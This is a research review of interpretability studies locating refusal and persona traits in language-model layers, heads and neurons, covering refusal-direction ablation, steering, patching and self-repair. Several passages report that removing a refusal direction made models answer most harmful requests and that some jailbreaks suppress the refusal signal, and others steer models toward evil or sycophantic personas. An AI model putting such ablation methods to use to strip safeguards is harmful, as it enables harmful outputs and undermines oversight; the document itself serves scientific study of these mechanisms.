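Arditi and colleagues ranked candidate vectors from all the layers by how much removing each one reduced refusal. Layer 12 of Llama 3 8B supplied the most effective direction, but because they always removed vectors across the whole network, that layer may not be the most sensitive one or the best place to intervene.

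They did add the vector at a single layer, but its effect only had to pass a minimum. In Llama 3 8B, adding it at layer 12 raised the average log-odds of refusing a harmless request to 7.68, equivalent to a probability above 99.9%. In Llama 3 70B, adding it at layer 25 brought them only to 0.126, or about 53%. The layer that supplied the best direction for removal in the larger model may therefore be a poor place to add it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) took the direction for removal from layer 12 of Llama 3 8B but added a direction at layer 16.

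Arditi and colleagues also looked for the source of the direction in Qwen 1.8B by measuring how much each attention head's output at the last token pointed along it. The eight heads that contributed most were in layers 10 to 14, just before the chosen layer, 15. This is consistent with a few middle layers writing the direction and the residual stream carrying it forward, though the evidence comes from one small model.

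### How many layers refusal depends on

To test how much the layer of removal matters, a 2026 replication on Llama 3.1 8B first removed each layer's own refusal direction at that layer alone. Removal at layer 12 had the largest effect. This is the same layer Arditi and colleagues had chosen in the closely related Llama 3 8B.

The replication then compared three kinds of removal on 100 harmful requests. Removing layer 12's direction at all 32 layers led the model to answer 97% of them, as did removing each layer's own direction. Removing each layer's own direction everywhere except layer 12 led it to answer 98%. The replication concludes that several layers support refusal redundantly and that no single layer is necessary.

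However, leaving out one layer is a weak test of redundancy. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers usually have similar directions, and removal at layer 13 would erase most of what was left in at layer 12. Leaving several consecutive layers untouched would be a better test.

Layer 12 still stands out. It had the largest effect when the replication changed only one layer, and its direction was the most effective when removed everywhere, lowering a finer-grained refusal score to −3.67, compared with −0.98 for the layers' own directions. One explanation for all these results is that the direction is mostly in place by about layer 12 and that blocks at many later layers use it. Layer 12 would then be a good place to find the direction, but refusal would also depend on later layers. This counts against the idea that refusal happens at one layer, but it doesn't contradict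 Arditi and colleagues, who claimed that refusal depends on one direction, not on one layer.

That direction also does not account for every refusal. With it removed, Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of test requests without a system prompt, but to only 4.4% with its default system prompt, which includes an instruction to avoid harmful content. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the model could still follow that instruction.

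Patching experiments have changed refusal at the late layers that Arditi and colleagues excluded. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) compared statements with matching questions in a 64-layer model, which refused 29.6% of the statements but only 8.3% of the questions. Copying activations from a question into the matching statement could remove the refusal. When the patch covered a region of 22 tokens, it worked equally well at all five layers tested, 51 to 55 (relative depth 0.80 to 0.86). When it covered only the last token, it removed refusal in four of seven cases at layers 51 to 54 and in five at layer 55. But a patch at a late layer carries over everything that earlier layers have computed, so its success doesn't show that the decision to refuse forms there.

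*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) studied refusals of harmless requests in a Llama model by patching one attention head at a time. This only occasionally turned a refusal into an answer, mostly when the head was in a late layer. Steering the whole residual stream at layer 30 had a much larger effect, reducing unnecessary refusals from 55% to 17.55%. The paper infers that many components contribute to refusal, so changing one is rarely enough.

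If neighbouring layers have similar effects, a range describes the location better than a single best layer. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) uses the term "causal band" for such a range. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts speech, an intervention at layer 16 changed the log-odds of a refusal opening over a compliant one by 7.10, which changes the odds by a factor of about 1,200. The band includes every layer with at least half that effect on the log-odds, or a factor of about 35 in the odds, so its width depends on the chosen threshold.

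*Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) found that the safeguards in a Llama 2 model were specific to layers, with different layers apparently guarding against different harmful requests. Refusal also depended on the model's representation of what kind of person the user was, and changing that representation had the most effect about a third of the way through the network. A curve of refusal by layer could therefore vary with the requests tested and the apparent user.

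### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Arditi and colleagues took their directions only from the fixed template tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 models.

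Harmfulness and refusal usually occur together. To separate them, Zhao and colleagues collected harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. At each layer, they measured whether these requests were closer to refused harmful requests or to accepted harmless ones.

At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to other harmless ones. At the last token of the prompt, these exceptions grouped instead by whether the model was about to accept or refuse them.

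A curve of "refusal" by layer can therefore mislead if it comes from only one token. For example, a probe trained on ordinary harmful and harmless requests at the last instruction token might score well from an early layer onwards because it detects harmfulness, even if the model hasn't yet decided to refuse. Such a probe would also flag harmful requests that the model goes on to answer. The same layers could give a different curve at the last token of the prompt.

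Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, computed one direction from the tokens of the request and another from the last token of the prompt. In four small instruction-tuned models, the two directions were about 73 degrees apart at the same layer. Each still separated harmful from harmless requests well when applied to the other's activations, with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99. The difference in token position may not explain the whole angle, because the first direction used the maximum of each activation dimension across the request's tokens, while the second used the activations at one token.

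Other positions may be important too. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) patched 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models and found that refusal forms most actively at the token just after the harmful phrase. In a long request, that token can come well before both positions that Zhao and colleagues compared.

### A changed judgement or a changed reply

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, but the two directions are quite different. Their cosine similarity in Llama 2 is only about 0.1. To find out what each one changes, Zhao and colleagues had the model judge a request instead of answering it. In one prompt, they told the model that the user wanted to make a cake and asked whether this could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

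Without steering, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". When the user wanted to make a bomb, the model answered "Certainly" without steering. Either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed that answer to "No".

The bomb example is more informative about the refusal direction. If this direction made the request seem more harmful, the model should have kept answering "Certainly". Instead it switched to "No", which here meant "harmless". This suggests that the direction makes negative words more likely, whatever they mean in context. In an online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't the same as refusing to answer. The researchers agreed that the "refusal rate" in this test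 was just the rate of "No", and described the direction's effect as shallow, directly bringing out refusal words.

That makes the cake example harder to interpret. If the refusal direction favours "No", it could hide a change in the model's judgement that would otherwise have produced "Certainly". Neutral answer words, such as "red" and "blue", would avoid this problem. The evidence about the harmfulness direction is stronger, because that direction moved the answer both ways and made the model say "Certainly" even though it usually leads to refusals.

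A model can represent a request as harmful at many layers and still answer it. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong, and that training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its representation of harmfulness. Llorente-Saguer tested public versions of small models from which others had removed the refusal direction, and found that harmful requests were about as easy to detect in these as in the originals, with AUROC differences of at most 0.003.

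### Refusal components in Gemma 2 9B

Models refuse for different reasons. Gemma 2 9B, for example, refuses to explain how to make a weapon or to reveal its system prompt. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, looked for separate components behind these two kinds of refusal. They computed one direction between harmful requests and neutral questions, and another between questions about the model itself and neutral questions. At layer 20 of 42, the two directions were about 75 degrees apart.

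They then removed the 250 SAE features that best distinguished each kind of request from neutral questions, at three layers. Another model rated the replies for compliance from 0 to 5. The table gives the average rise in compliance for the matching kind of request.

| Layer | Relative depth | Harmful-content features removed | Self-reference features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.21 | +0.05 | +0.35 |
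| 20 | 0.48 | +0.85 | +0.20 |
| 31 | 0.74 | +0.75 | +0.20 |

The self-reference component has some effect from layer 9, while the harmful-content component has almost none until layer 20. Khindkar and Povarova take this difference as evidence that two separate mechanisms produce the refusals, rather than one shared mechanism fed by two detectors.

The evidence for the early start is weak. Each rating covers about 20 prompts. Removing the self-reference features at layer 9 reduced firm refusals from 60% to 45%, a difference of three prompts. Removing them at layer 20 reduced firm refusals from 65% to 40%, a difference of five prompts, even though compliance rose less than at layer 9 and the confidence interval for that rise includes zero. The researchers also tested only three layers, so the harmful-content component could start to matter anywhere between layers 10 and 20.

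At layer 31, removing the harmful-content features also changed the wording of refusals, from first-person statements that Gemma could not help to impersonal warnings that the request was dangerous. The most distinctive features at this layer concerned apologies and warnings, while those at layer 9 concerned procedures such as step-by-step guides. Khindkar and Povarova suggest that layer 31 handles the language of refusal more than the content of the request.

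Intervening at layer 20, as well as at layer 31, changes how Gemma words its refusals. With the harmful-content direction added at layer 20, Gemma mostly kept refusing questions about itself but began to talk about danger and harm. Such words rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 for random directions.

They repeated this experiment on the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, where the rate without steering was 1.72. The table shows how the rate changed with layer and strength.

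| Layer | Relative depth | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1.0 | Strength 1.5 | Strength 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.46 | 2.79 | 6.37 | 5.43 | 4.45 |
| 16 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 2.32 | Incoherent | Incoherent |
| 18 | 0.69 | 2.71 | 1.99 | Incoherent | Incoherent |
| 20 | 0.77 | 1.79 | Incoherent | Incoherent | Incoherent |

"Incoherent" means that at least 40% of the replies had broken down. Layer 12 had the largest effect overall, but layer 16 had the largest effect at the lowest strength. Layer 12 may therefore have had the largest overall effect because replies stay coherent under stronger interventions there, not because the layer is more closely connected to refusal.

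### Many directions with a similar effect

Joad and colleagues compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different kinds typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet adding any one of these directions at layer 20 had nearly the same effect. The model refused 92% to 100% of the requests it should refuse and 93% to 100% of those it should answer. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. Some directions led the model to mention illegality or harm, while others led it to point out that it isn't human.

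The similarity may partly be a ceiling effect, since differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses almost everything. Removing directions at every layer showed larger differences. In Gemma, removing the direction for any one kind changed at most 14.1% of refusals on a mixed test set, while removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds changed 81.1%. The paper also reports that removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on some narrower sets of harmful requests, so the result depends heavily on the test set.

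To explain these findings, Joad and colleagues suggest that many kinds of refusal share a small core of SAE features and also involve others specific to a topic or style. If they are right, a layer that matters for one kind of refusal may matter less for another. The choice of layer is also only loosely fixed, since Joad and colleagues used layer 14 in Qwen 7B, while Arditi and colleagues had chosen layer 17.

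### Intervening where a probe works best

Models can also refuse because they don't know the answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained probes on the activation just before the reply to predict whether a model would decline a factual question or give a wrong answer. As a control, Kazei compared the probes with classifiers given only features of the question. The probes were more accurate by 16.3 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B and 7.4 in Qwen 3 1.7B. In Llama 3.2 3B the difference was only 2.2 points, which was within the normal variation between tests.

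Kazei then steered each model at the layer where its probe worked best. In Gemma this was layer 19 of 26, a relative depth of 0.73, and in the strongest case steering turned 87% of wrong answers into refusals. In Llama it was layer 28, the deepest layer, and the clearest effect was a small drop in refusals, from 15 out of 15 to 12 out of 15, when steering away from refusal.

The contrast between the models is less clear than these figures suggest. Gemma reached 87% only with a push many times longer than the typical activation. With pushes shorter than the activation, the figure was 30% to 40%, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. Llama already refused 97.5% of the recent questions that it could not answer correctly, which left only 12 wrong answers to convert into refusals. The small effect in Llama may therefore be due more to a lack of suitable cases than to weak influence.

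The layer at which a model is steered also limits what steering can do. In Qwen, Kazei steered the last token of the prompt after the final layer, where the only remaining step is to choose the next token. Nearly every reply then opened with typical refusal words such as "As of", but only 30% of the wrong answers became full refusals. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing any activations, produced about the same rate. Steering at this point can only affect the reply through its first word, so the experiment can't show whether steering an earlier layer would influence the decision to refuse. Kazei leaves steering at earlier layers to future work.

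## Tracing persona to particular attention heads and neurons

The residual stream combines the outputs of all earlier blocks, so steering it can't show which component produced a trait. To find the source, some researchers have examined individual blocks, attention heads and neurons.

### Why the stream hides its sources

Like the stream itself, a difference in means computed from it is a sum. At a given layer,

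v(stream) = v(embedding) + sum of v(block) over all earlier blocks,

where v(block) is the difference in means of one block's output. Suppose that the attention block at layer 8 writes an extra (3, 0) when the trait is present, the one at layer 20 writes an extra (0, 4), and no other block responds to the trait. The direction in the stream is then (3, 0) from layer 8 to layer 20 and (3, 4) afterwards. A researcher who steers along (3, 4) at layer 25 is using both contributions, although layer 25 wrote neither.

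The example also suggests looking for a source where the direction turns sharply. Here it turns by 53 degrees after layer 20 and then stays constant. A sharp turn means that a block has written a lot in a new direction.

### A sharp turn after one attention block

Izawa and colleagues looked for such turns in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a defeatist character. For each persona, the models answered 20 questions under five pairs of system prompts, one calling for the trait and one discouraging it. The researchers averaged the activations over each reply and computed the difference in means at the input and output of every attention and feed-forward block.

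The direction in the stream changed gradually in the early layers. It turned sharply after the attention block of layer 20 in Qwen (relative depth 0.71) and layer 14 in Llama (0.44), then stayed nearly constant to the end. All six personas followed this pattern. The researchers also tracked the models' average activations on 1,000 ordinary questions. These did not change sharply at layer 14 in Llama and showed a similar but weaker change in Qwen, so the turn isn't just a general change in how the models process text.

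A block can write a large difference that later layers don't use, so Izawa and colleagues also steered each block's output separately, under system prompts that discouraged the trait. They report that only the attention block at the turn raised the trait substantially, and that feed-forward blocks had very little effect. The result for Qwen fits the layer test by Feng and colleagues, in which steering the same model also worked best at layer 20. The exception was hallucination, for which steering Qwen worked best at layer 19.

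The researchers multiplied each block's own difference in means by 2.5, so this test favours blocks with a large difference, which got a larger push than the others. That is reasonable when looking for the source of a trait, but it doesn't show whether an equally large push at another block would have worked as well.

### Three heads in each model

An attention block's output is the sum of what its heads write, so researchers can divide it further. Izawa and colleagues gave each head a contribution score,

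s(head) = v(head) · v(block),

where v(head) is the difference in means of what that head writes to the stream, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose a block has three heads, which write (3, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 1). The block writes their sum, (3, 2), and the scores are 11, 3 and −1. They add up to 13, the squared length of the block's vector, so each score is that head's share of the total. A negative score means that the head works against the others.

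Heads 3, 5 and 28 in layer 20 of Qwen scored highest for every persona, as did heads 24, 30 and 32 in layer 14 of Llama. Steering any of these heads alone strengthened the trait, but the most effective head varied by persona. For hallucination in Qwen, the researchers instead steered heads 8, 9 and 11 of layer 19, so the highest-scoring heads in layer 20 weren't the best to steer for every trait.

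They then tested whether the persona depends on these heads. They gave Qwen a system prompt that called for the persona and set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero, starting with layer 20 and adding layers 15, 19, 24 and 18 in turn. The trait score fell rapidly over the first three layers and hardly changed over the last two. Izawa and colleagues conclude that the heads in layers 24 and 18 matter little, but much of the trait had already gone before those heads were zeroed. Their other control is more convincing. Zeroing randomly chosen heads did not produce the same drop, although they report this only for Qwen. They chose layers 15 and 19 because steering there had strengthened the trait, which suggests that the three heads in layer 20 are not its only source.

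### Loss of coherence under steering

The search for a source had a practical aim, because strong steering can make a model's text incoherent. In one example, Izawa and colleagues told Qwen to be humorous, asked it how to recycle household items and steered the stream further towards humour. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 100.

| Steering coefficient | Humour | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
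| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 |

By the end, the reply was mostly the word "like". Common benchmarks can miss this kind of failure. For every persona except hallucination, scores on the MMLU knowledge test changed by at most 0.5%, even at strengths where the text was incoherent.

Izawa and colleagues suggest that a direction taken from the stream includes unrelated material from earlier blocks, and that steering amplifies this material. They therefore compared several places to steer within the chosen layer. For each place, they calculated the average trait score that steering could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above. The table gives the results for adding humour to Qwen.

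| Where they steered | Average humour score |
|---|---|
| Stream after the feed-forward block | 17.8 |
| Stream after the attention block | 29.6 |
| Output of the attention block | 28.9 |
| Three highest-scoring heads | 60.7 |
| The same heads plus two that work against them | 41.1 |

The researchers both added and suppressed each of the six personas, which gave 12 comparisons per model. Steering the three heads gave the best result in 11 comparisons for Qwen and nine for Llama. The exceptions in Llama were adding evil, sycophancy and hallucination, where steering the stream after the attention block worked better. For hallucination, steering the stream scored 56.3 and steering the heads scored 38.5, but these scores are harder to interpret because the judge's definition of coherence also penalises hallucinations.

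The gain in coherence is large, but it comes more from the direction of the added vector than from where it is added. Adding a fixed vector to a head's output also adds a fixed vector to the residual stream immediately after the attention block, so steering three heads differs from steering the stream at that point only in the vector added. The results suggest that these heads supply a cleaner trait direction than the stream does, but don't show that the model is more sensitive at one place than at the other.

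The evidence for a single source also comes from two small models. In Gemma 3 12B, Izawa and colleagues found that steering the attention output worked at many layers between 18 and 28, and the direction in the residual stream had no single clear turn. In Qwen3 30B, layers 27, 32 and 39 all worked, and the best one depended on the trait. Both models still had a few high-scoring heads. The researchers suggest that larger models spread the same function over more layers, but these two also differ from the smaller ones in architecture, so size may not be the reason.

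### Choosing heads by probe accuracy

An earlier method, introduced in *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), selected attention heads by probe accuracy. The aim was to make LLaMA 7B more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Li, Patel and colleagues paired the questions with true and false answers, then trained a separate linear probe on the output of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to tell the true answers from the false ones. Accuracy was close to chance for many heads but reached 83.3% for the best one, in layer 14.

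They then steered the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, pushing each along its own difference in means. Their main score combines how often the answers are true with how often they are informative, so a model can't score well by always declining to comment. They tuned the steering strength separately for each method of choosing what to change.

| What they steered | Combined score | True answers |
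|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| All heads | 35.4% | 37.1% |
| Single numbers with the largest probe weights | 39.2% | 55.3% |
| 48 heads with the most accurate probes | 42.3% | 45.1% |

Steering single numbers chosen from across all the heads gave the most true answers, but it made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Li and colleagues conclude that steering only some heads helps and that choosing whole heads is a good way to limit the steering.

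The controls test the steering direction more thoroughly than the choice of heads. Steering along random directions gave a combined score of only 31.2%, so the direction clearly matters. An equivalent test for the choice of heads would steer 48 random heads, or 48 with less accurate probes, each along its own difference in means. The comparison with steering all heads can't replace this test, because it also changes the number of heads. Without that test, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from choosing heads by probe accuracy.

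### Neurons chosen by differences in activation

Other researchers have looked for personality in single neurons of the feed-forward blocks. A neuron here is one of the intermediate values that a block computes before adding its output to the residual stream. Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation.

Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3 8B answer questions in character, for example as an extravert and then as an introvert. They selected neurons whose chance of being active differed by more than 10 percentage points between the two roles. This gave about 20,000 neurons per trait, mostly in the deeper layers. They linked the neurons' location to earlier work that found that late feed-forward blocks are important for conceptual knowledge.

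For agreeableness and neuroticism, they also activated the selected neurons in one layer at a time, or in five consecutive layers. The middle layers affected personality most and the deep layers least. The deep layers contained more of the selected neurons, so the number of neurons edited can't explain their weaker effect. Editing all the layers worked better than editing any small group of them.

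One likely reason for the mismatch is that many later neurons respond to a trait that an early block has written, whether or not they help produce the behaviour. Counting them is therefore a poor way to find the behaviour's source.

The count is also unstable. *Beyond Static Personas* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same model, source of questions and 10-point threshold, but selected neurons separately for 30 topics, such as technology or relationships. In its main analysis, the selected neurons are most concentrated in the middle layers, but its appendix says they are most concentrated in the middle and final layers. For a new question, the method strengthens the neurons selected for the most similar topics. It scored 9.59 out of 10 for personality, compared with 9.43 for the method of Deng and colleagues. This suggests that selecting by topic helps slightly, but it doesn't show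 which layers matter, because both methods edit neurons throughout the network.

*DPN-LE* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the activations to choose layers as well as neurons. The researchers gave the models 1,000 prompts describing a character high in a trait and 1,000 describing one low in it, then plotted the neuron activations at the last token of each prompt. The two groups separated clearly from layer 12 onward in Llama 3 8B (relative depth 0.38) and from layer 14 onward in Qwen 2.5 7B (0.50). The prompts contained the character descriptions, so the plots may show where the model represents the instruction.

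To choose neurons, they first divided each neuron's difference in means by its typical spread,

d = (mean with high trait − mean with low trait) / pooled standard deviation,

and required d to be above 0.8 or below −0.8. This alone excluded surprisingly few. At layer 12 of Llama, an average of 29% of neurons passed, and for openness the figure was 41%. They therefore also required the difference in means to be among the largest 0.5%, which left about 72 neurons per layer. They edited these in every layer from 12 to 31 in Llama and from 14 to 27 in Qwen.

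Using far fewer neurons, the method scored 9.11 for personality in Llama, but its replies were less fluent than those from Deng and colleagues' method. Zheng and colleagues also report that it does less damage to other abilities. On GSM8K, a test of school maths, their edits lowered Llama's score by an average of 10.3 points when strengthening a trait and 5.1 when weakening one, compared with 16.0 and 40.8 for the older method. The advantage may be smaller than these figures suggest, because Zheng and colleagues measured the losses at a strength where their method scored only 8.02 for personality, and because Deng and colleagues had reported a loss of at most 4.1 points for the older method on the same model and test.

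Neuron edits can strongly affect a persona even though Izawa and colleagues found that steering feed-forward outputs hardly changes it. Both results can hold because Izawa and colleagues steered one block at a time, while the neuron studies edited many layers together, and small effects can add up. The neuron edits therefore don't identify the source of a persona, which the single-block tests try to do.

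Zheng and colleagues also did not test the choice of layer 12 or 14 as the starting point. They varied the strength of the edit and the number of neurons, but always chose neurons by the size of their activation differences and began at the layer where the plots separated. A matched test would edit 72 randomly chosen neurons per layer with pushes of the same size, then repeat the original procedure on an equally long block of layers that starts earlier.

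## What an intervention leaves open about location

A vector added at one layer also reaches every later layer, so successful steering shows only that some later computation responds to the vector. The layer where steering works best may therefore not be the layer where the model stores the trait.

### How an added vector travels

Suppose that a model normally writes a persona at layer 14 and that blocks at layer 20 turn it into word choices. Steering at layer 10 or layer 16 can bring out the persona, because the added vector is still in the residual stream at layer 20, but steering at layer 22 is too late. A graph of steering effect against depth would drop after layer 20 and would not show that the model writes the persona at layer 14.

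*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) expresses the stream at the end of the network as

h(final) = h + αv + R(α),

where h is the stream at the steered layer and R(α) is the sum of everything that later blocks add. Each block rescales its input before using it, so R(α) stays below a fixed limit however large α becomes. Under very strong steering, αv therefore makes up most of the final stream, and the output depends mainly on which tokens v itself favours. Such a push can change the text even if no later block uses the direction.

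An injection near the output can make certain words more likely, but few layers remain to build a reply around them. Kazei's steering is the extreme case because it acts after the final layer.

Very early injections have a different problem, because the vector can fade in later layers. The stream usually gets longer with depth, so a vector half as long as the stream at layer 2 may be a small fraction of it by layer 25. Later blocks can also cancel part of the vector. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), on whether models can detect injected vectors, measured how much of the disturbance still pointed along the vector at each later layer, and found that it decayed exponentially. The growth of the stream can't explain this, because the paper measured absolute length, not length relative to the stream. The paper partly attributes the weak effect of late injections, such as at layer 20, to this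 decay. But a late injection has the fewest layers in which to decay, so the small number of remaining layers is a better explanation.

Steering may also work for different reasons at different layers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a separate steering vector for each layer to reproduce the reasoning gains of reinforcement learning. The change that an early layer's vector caused at a later layer was nearly perpendicular to the later layer's own vector, which suggests that the early vector does not work by reproducing the later one. Even a smooth graph of steering effect by layer may therefore combine several mechanisms.

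### Following the effect from layer to layer

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) used probes to follow a steering effect through the network. They had Llama 3.1 8B read short stories and rate, after each sentence, how happy, sad or frightening the story was so far. Linear probes on layer 9 predicted these ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the activations came from the story without the rating question.

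The researchers then steered with the probe's weights at a single layer and measured the effect with probes at later layers. The shift towards happiness appeared at the steered layer, faded within a few layers and did not change the model's ratings. When they steered layers 7 to 14 together, the shift lasted to the output. Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to later layers correcting the disturbance. The capping experiments of Lu and colleagues also worked only when applied to a block of layers.

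Steering with the difference in means, however, worked at a single layer, so the effect of single-layer steering does not always fade in this model. The fading probably has something to do with the probe's direction, which later blocks may leave unused or overwrite, as in the two-number example. Steering eight layers also adds more in total than steering one, so a fair comparison would add as much at the single layer as at the eight combined.

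A researcher who tried only the probe direction, one layer at a time, might have concluded that no layer of this model controls its judgement of a story's mood. Trying a second direction and a range of layers led to the opposite conclusion.

### Self-repair

Researchers have studied similar compensation, called self-repair, since at least 2023, mostly by removing components. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer during factual recall, another increased its effect.

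Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single attention heads. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, which is the score that the model converts into a probability. They replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

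If ablating a head removes its entire direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The measured effect of 0.2 would understate the head's usual contribution by more than half.

Self-repair was common in the later layers of several models, but it was incomplete and very uneven. For some tokens it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. Part of the self-repair, possibly 30%, came from the final rescaling step and involved no other head or neuron. Removing a head's output usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, and the rescaling then enlarges everything that is left.

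Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation is present before any ablation. They had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Certain later neurons opposed the verdict even in the undisturbed model. As the researchers weakened the main signal, this opposition shrank in proportion, which looks like repair if one compares only the runs before and after ablation. Of 81 later directions, 52 opposed the main signal in this way and 16 reinforced it.

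The study also shows why different kinds of ablation can disagree. Suppose a neuron has a value of 3 for a true statement and 1 for the matching false one, so its neutral value is 2. Setting it to 0, a common way of removing a neuron, pushes it past the value for a false statement. This reverses and exaggerates the signal when the statement is true, and strengthens the signal it was meant to remove when the statement is false. Ahmad and colleagues describe zeroing, averaging and resampling as different doses of one intervention, with the size of the dose depending on the data.

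The experiments tested a one-word verdict, not a persona, so we don't know how often such compensation affects character traits. But self-repair, like the redundancy seen in refusal, is a reason why ablating a layer that matters may change nothing. Freezing the later components at their normal outputs during the ablation would help show whether self-repair had hidden an effect.

Models can also recover from steering by reading what they have already written. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered Llama 3.3 70B at layer 33 with SAE features unrelated to the question. In 3.8% of replies, the model went off topic, announced a mistake and gave a better answer while the steering continued. It never did this in 7,892 replies without steering. When the researchers gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected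 itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases. Much of the recovery therefore comes from reading the text rather than from detecting the steering vector. As a result, a score for the whole reply can understate the initial effect of steering.

### How much a removal removes

An ablation can also have no effect because it fails to remove the trait. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tested this on BERT, using sentences such as one about a boy with some keys who locks a door. To choose between "lock" and "locks", the model must recognize that the subject, "boy", is singular and ignore the plural "keys".

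The researchers altered the activations to change or remove the subject's number, then checked the result with separate probes not used in the intervention. Completeness measures how fully the intervention changed the target property. Selectivity, a term Hewitt and Liang used for something else, here measures how little the intervention changed the other property, the number of "keys". Both run from 0 to 1, and reliability is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. The table gives results for the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

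| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes the property by repeated linear projection | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes a small linear subspace | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Switches the property to its other value, linearly | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches it using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

INLP, the repeated removal procedure that Elazar and colleagues used, relied on the same classifiers as AlterRep. Switching grammatical number from singular to plural with AlterRep worked far better than trying to remove it with INLP.

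Some of that gap may come from the test. A removal counts as complete only if the checking probe gives singular and plural equal probability, but Canby and colleagues never trained that probe on activations from which the property had been removed. On such unfamiliar input, it might assign one of them a high probability even when no usable information remains. They consider this a likely reason for the low scores and point out that no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number. Similarly, there could be no examples of an assistant without a persona.

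The methods' reliability also changed from layer to layer, which matters more for questions about depth. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. A graph of ablation effect by layer may therefore partly reflect how well the chosen method works at each layer. BERT has only 12 layers, and the task is grammatical, so the switch at layer 10 may not apply to chat models.

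### Activations outside the normal range

An intervention can also produce activations that the model would never reach by itself. Suppose the normal activations for some group lie within a distance of 1 from their average. One activation is at (0.8, 0) from that average and another is at (0, 0.8). Copying the first number from the first into the second gives (0.8, 0.8), which is 1.13 from the average and so outside the normal range, even though each number is ordinary by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that patching single coordinates will eventually create such points in a simple setting like this one, and finds that they are common in practice.

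A patched activation outside the normal range isn't always harmful, since later layers may ignore the unusual part. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score replies, flags a patched activation if it is unusually far from the normal distribution, and classifies it as harmful if the patch also has at least a tenth of the original effect. But a valid patch should also have a large effect, so this rule can't distinguish a valid mechanism from a spurious one. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses this by building cases in which the harmful interventions are known and scoring detectors against them.

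Simpler controls already rule out some errors. One is to add random directions of the same length at every layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures how sensitive each layer is to such disturbances by adding ten random vectors, each 1% as long as the activation, and calculating

sensitivity = average change in the output logits / length of the added vector.

A highly sensitive layer may look like a good place to steer no matter which direction is used. Subtracting the effect of random vectors from that of the trait direction would partly correct for this. But random vectors are a weak control, because most of them point in directions along which activations hardly vary. A direction for an unrelated trait, or one computed from shuffled labels, is a stricter control.

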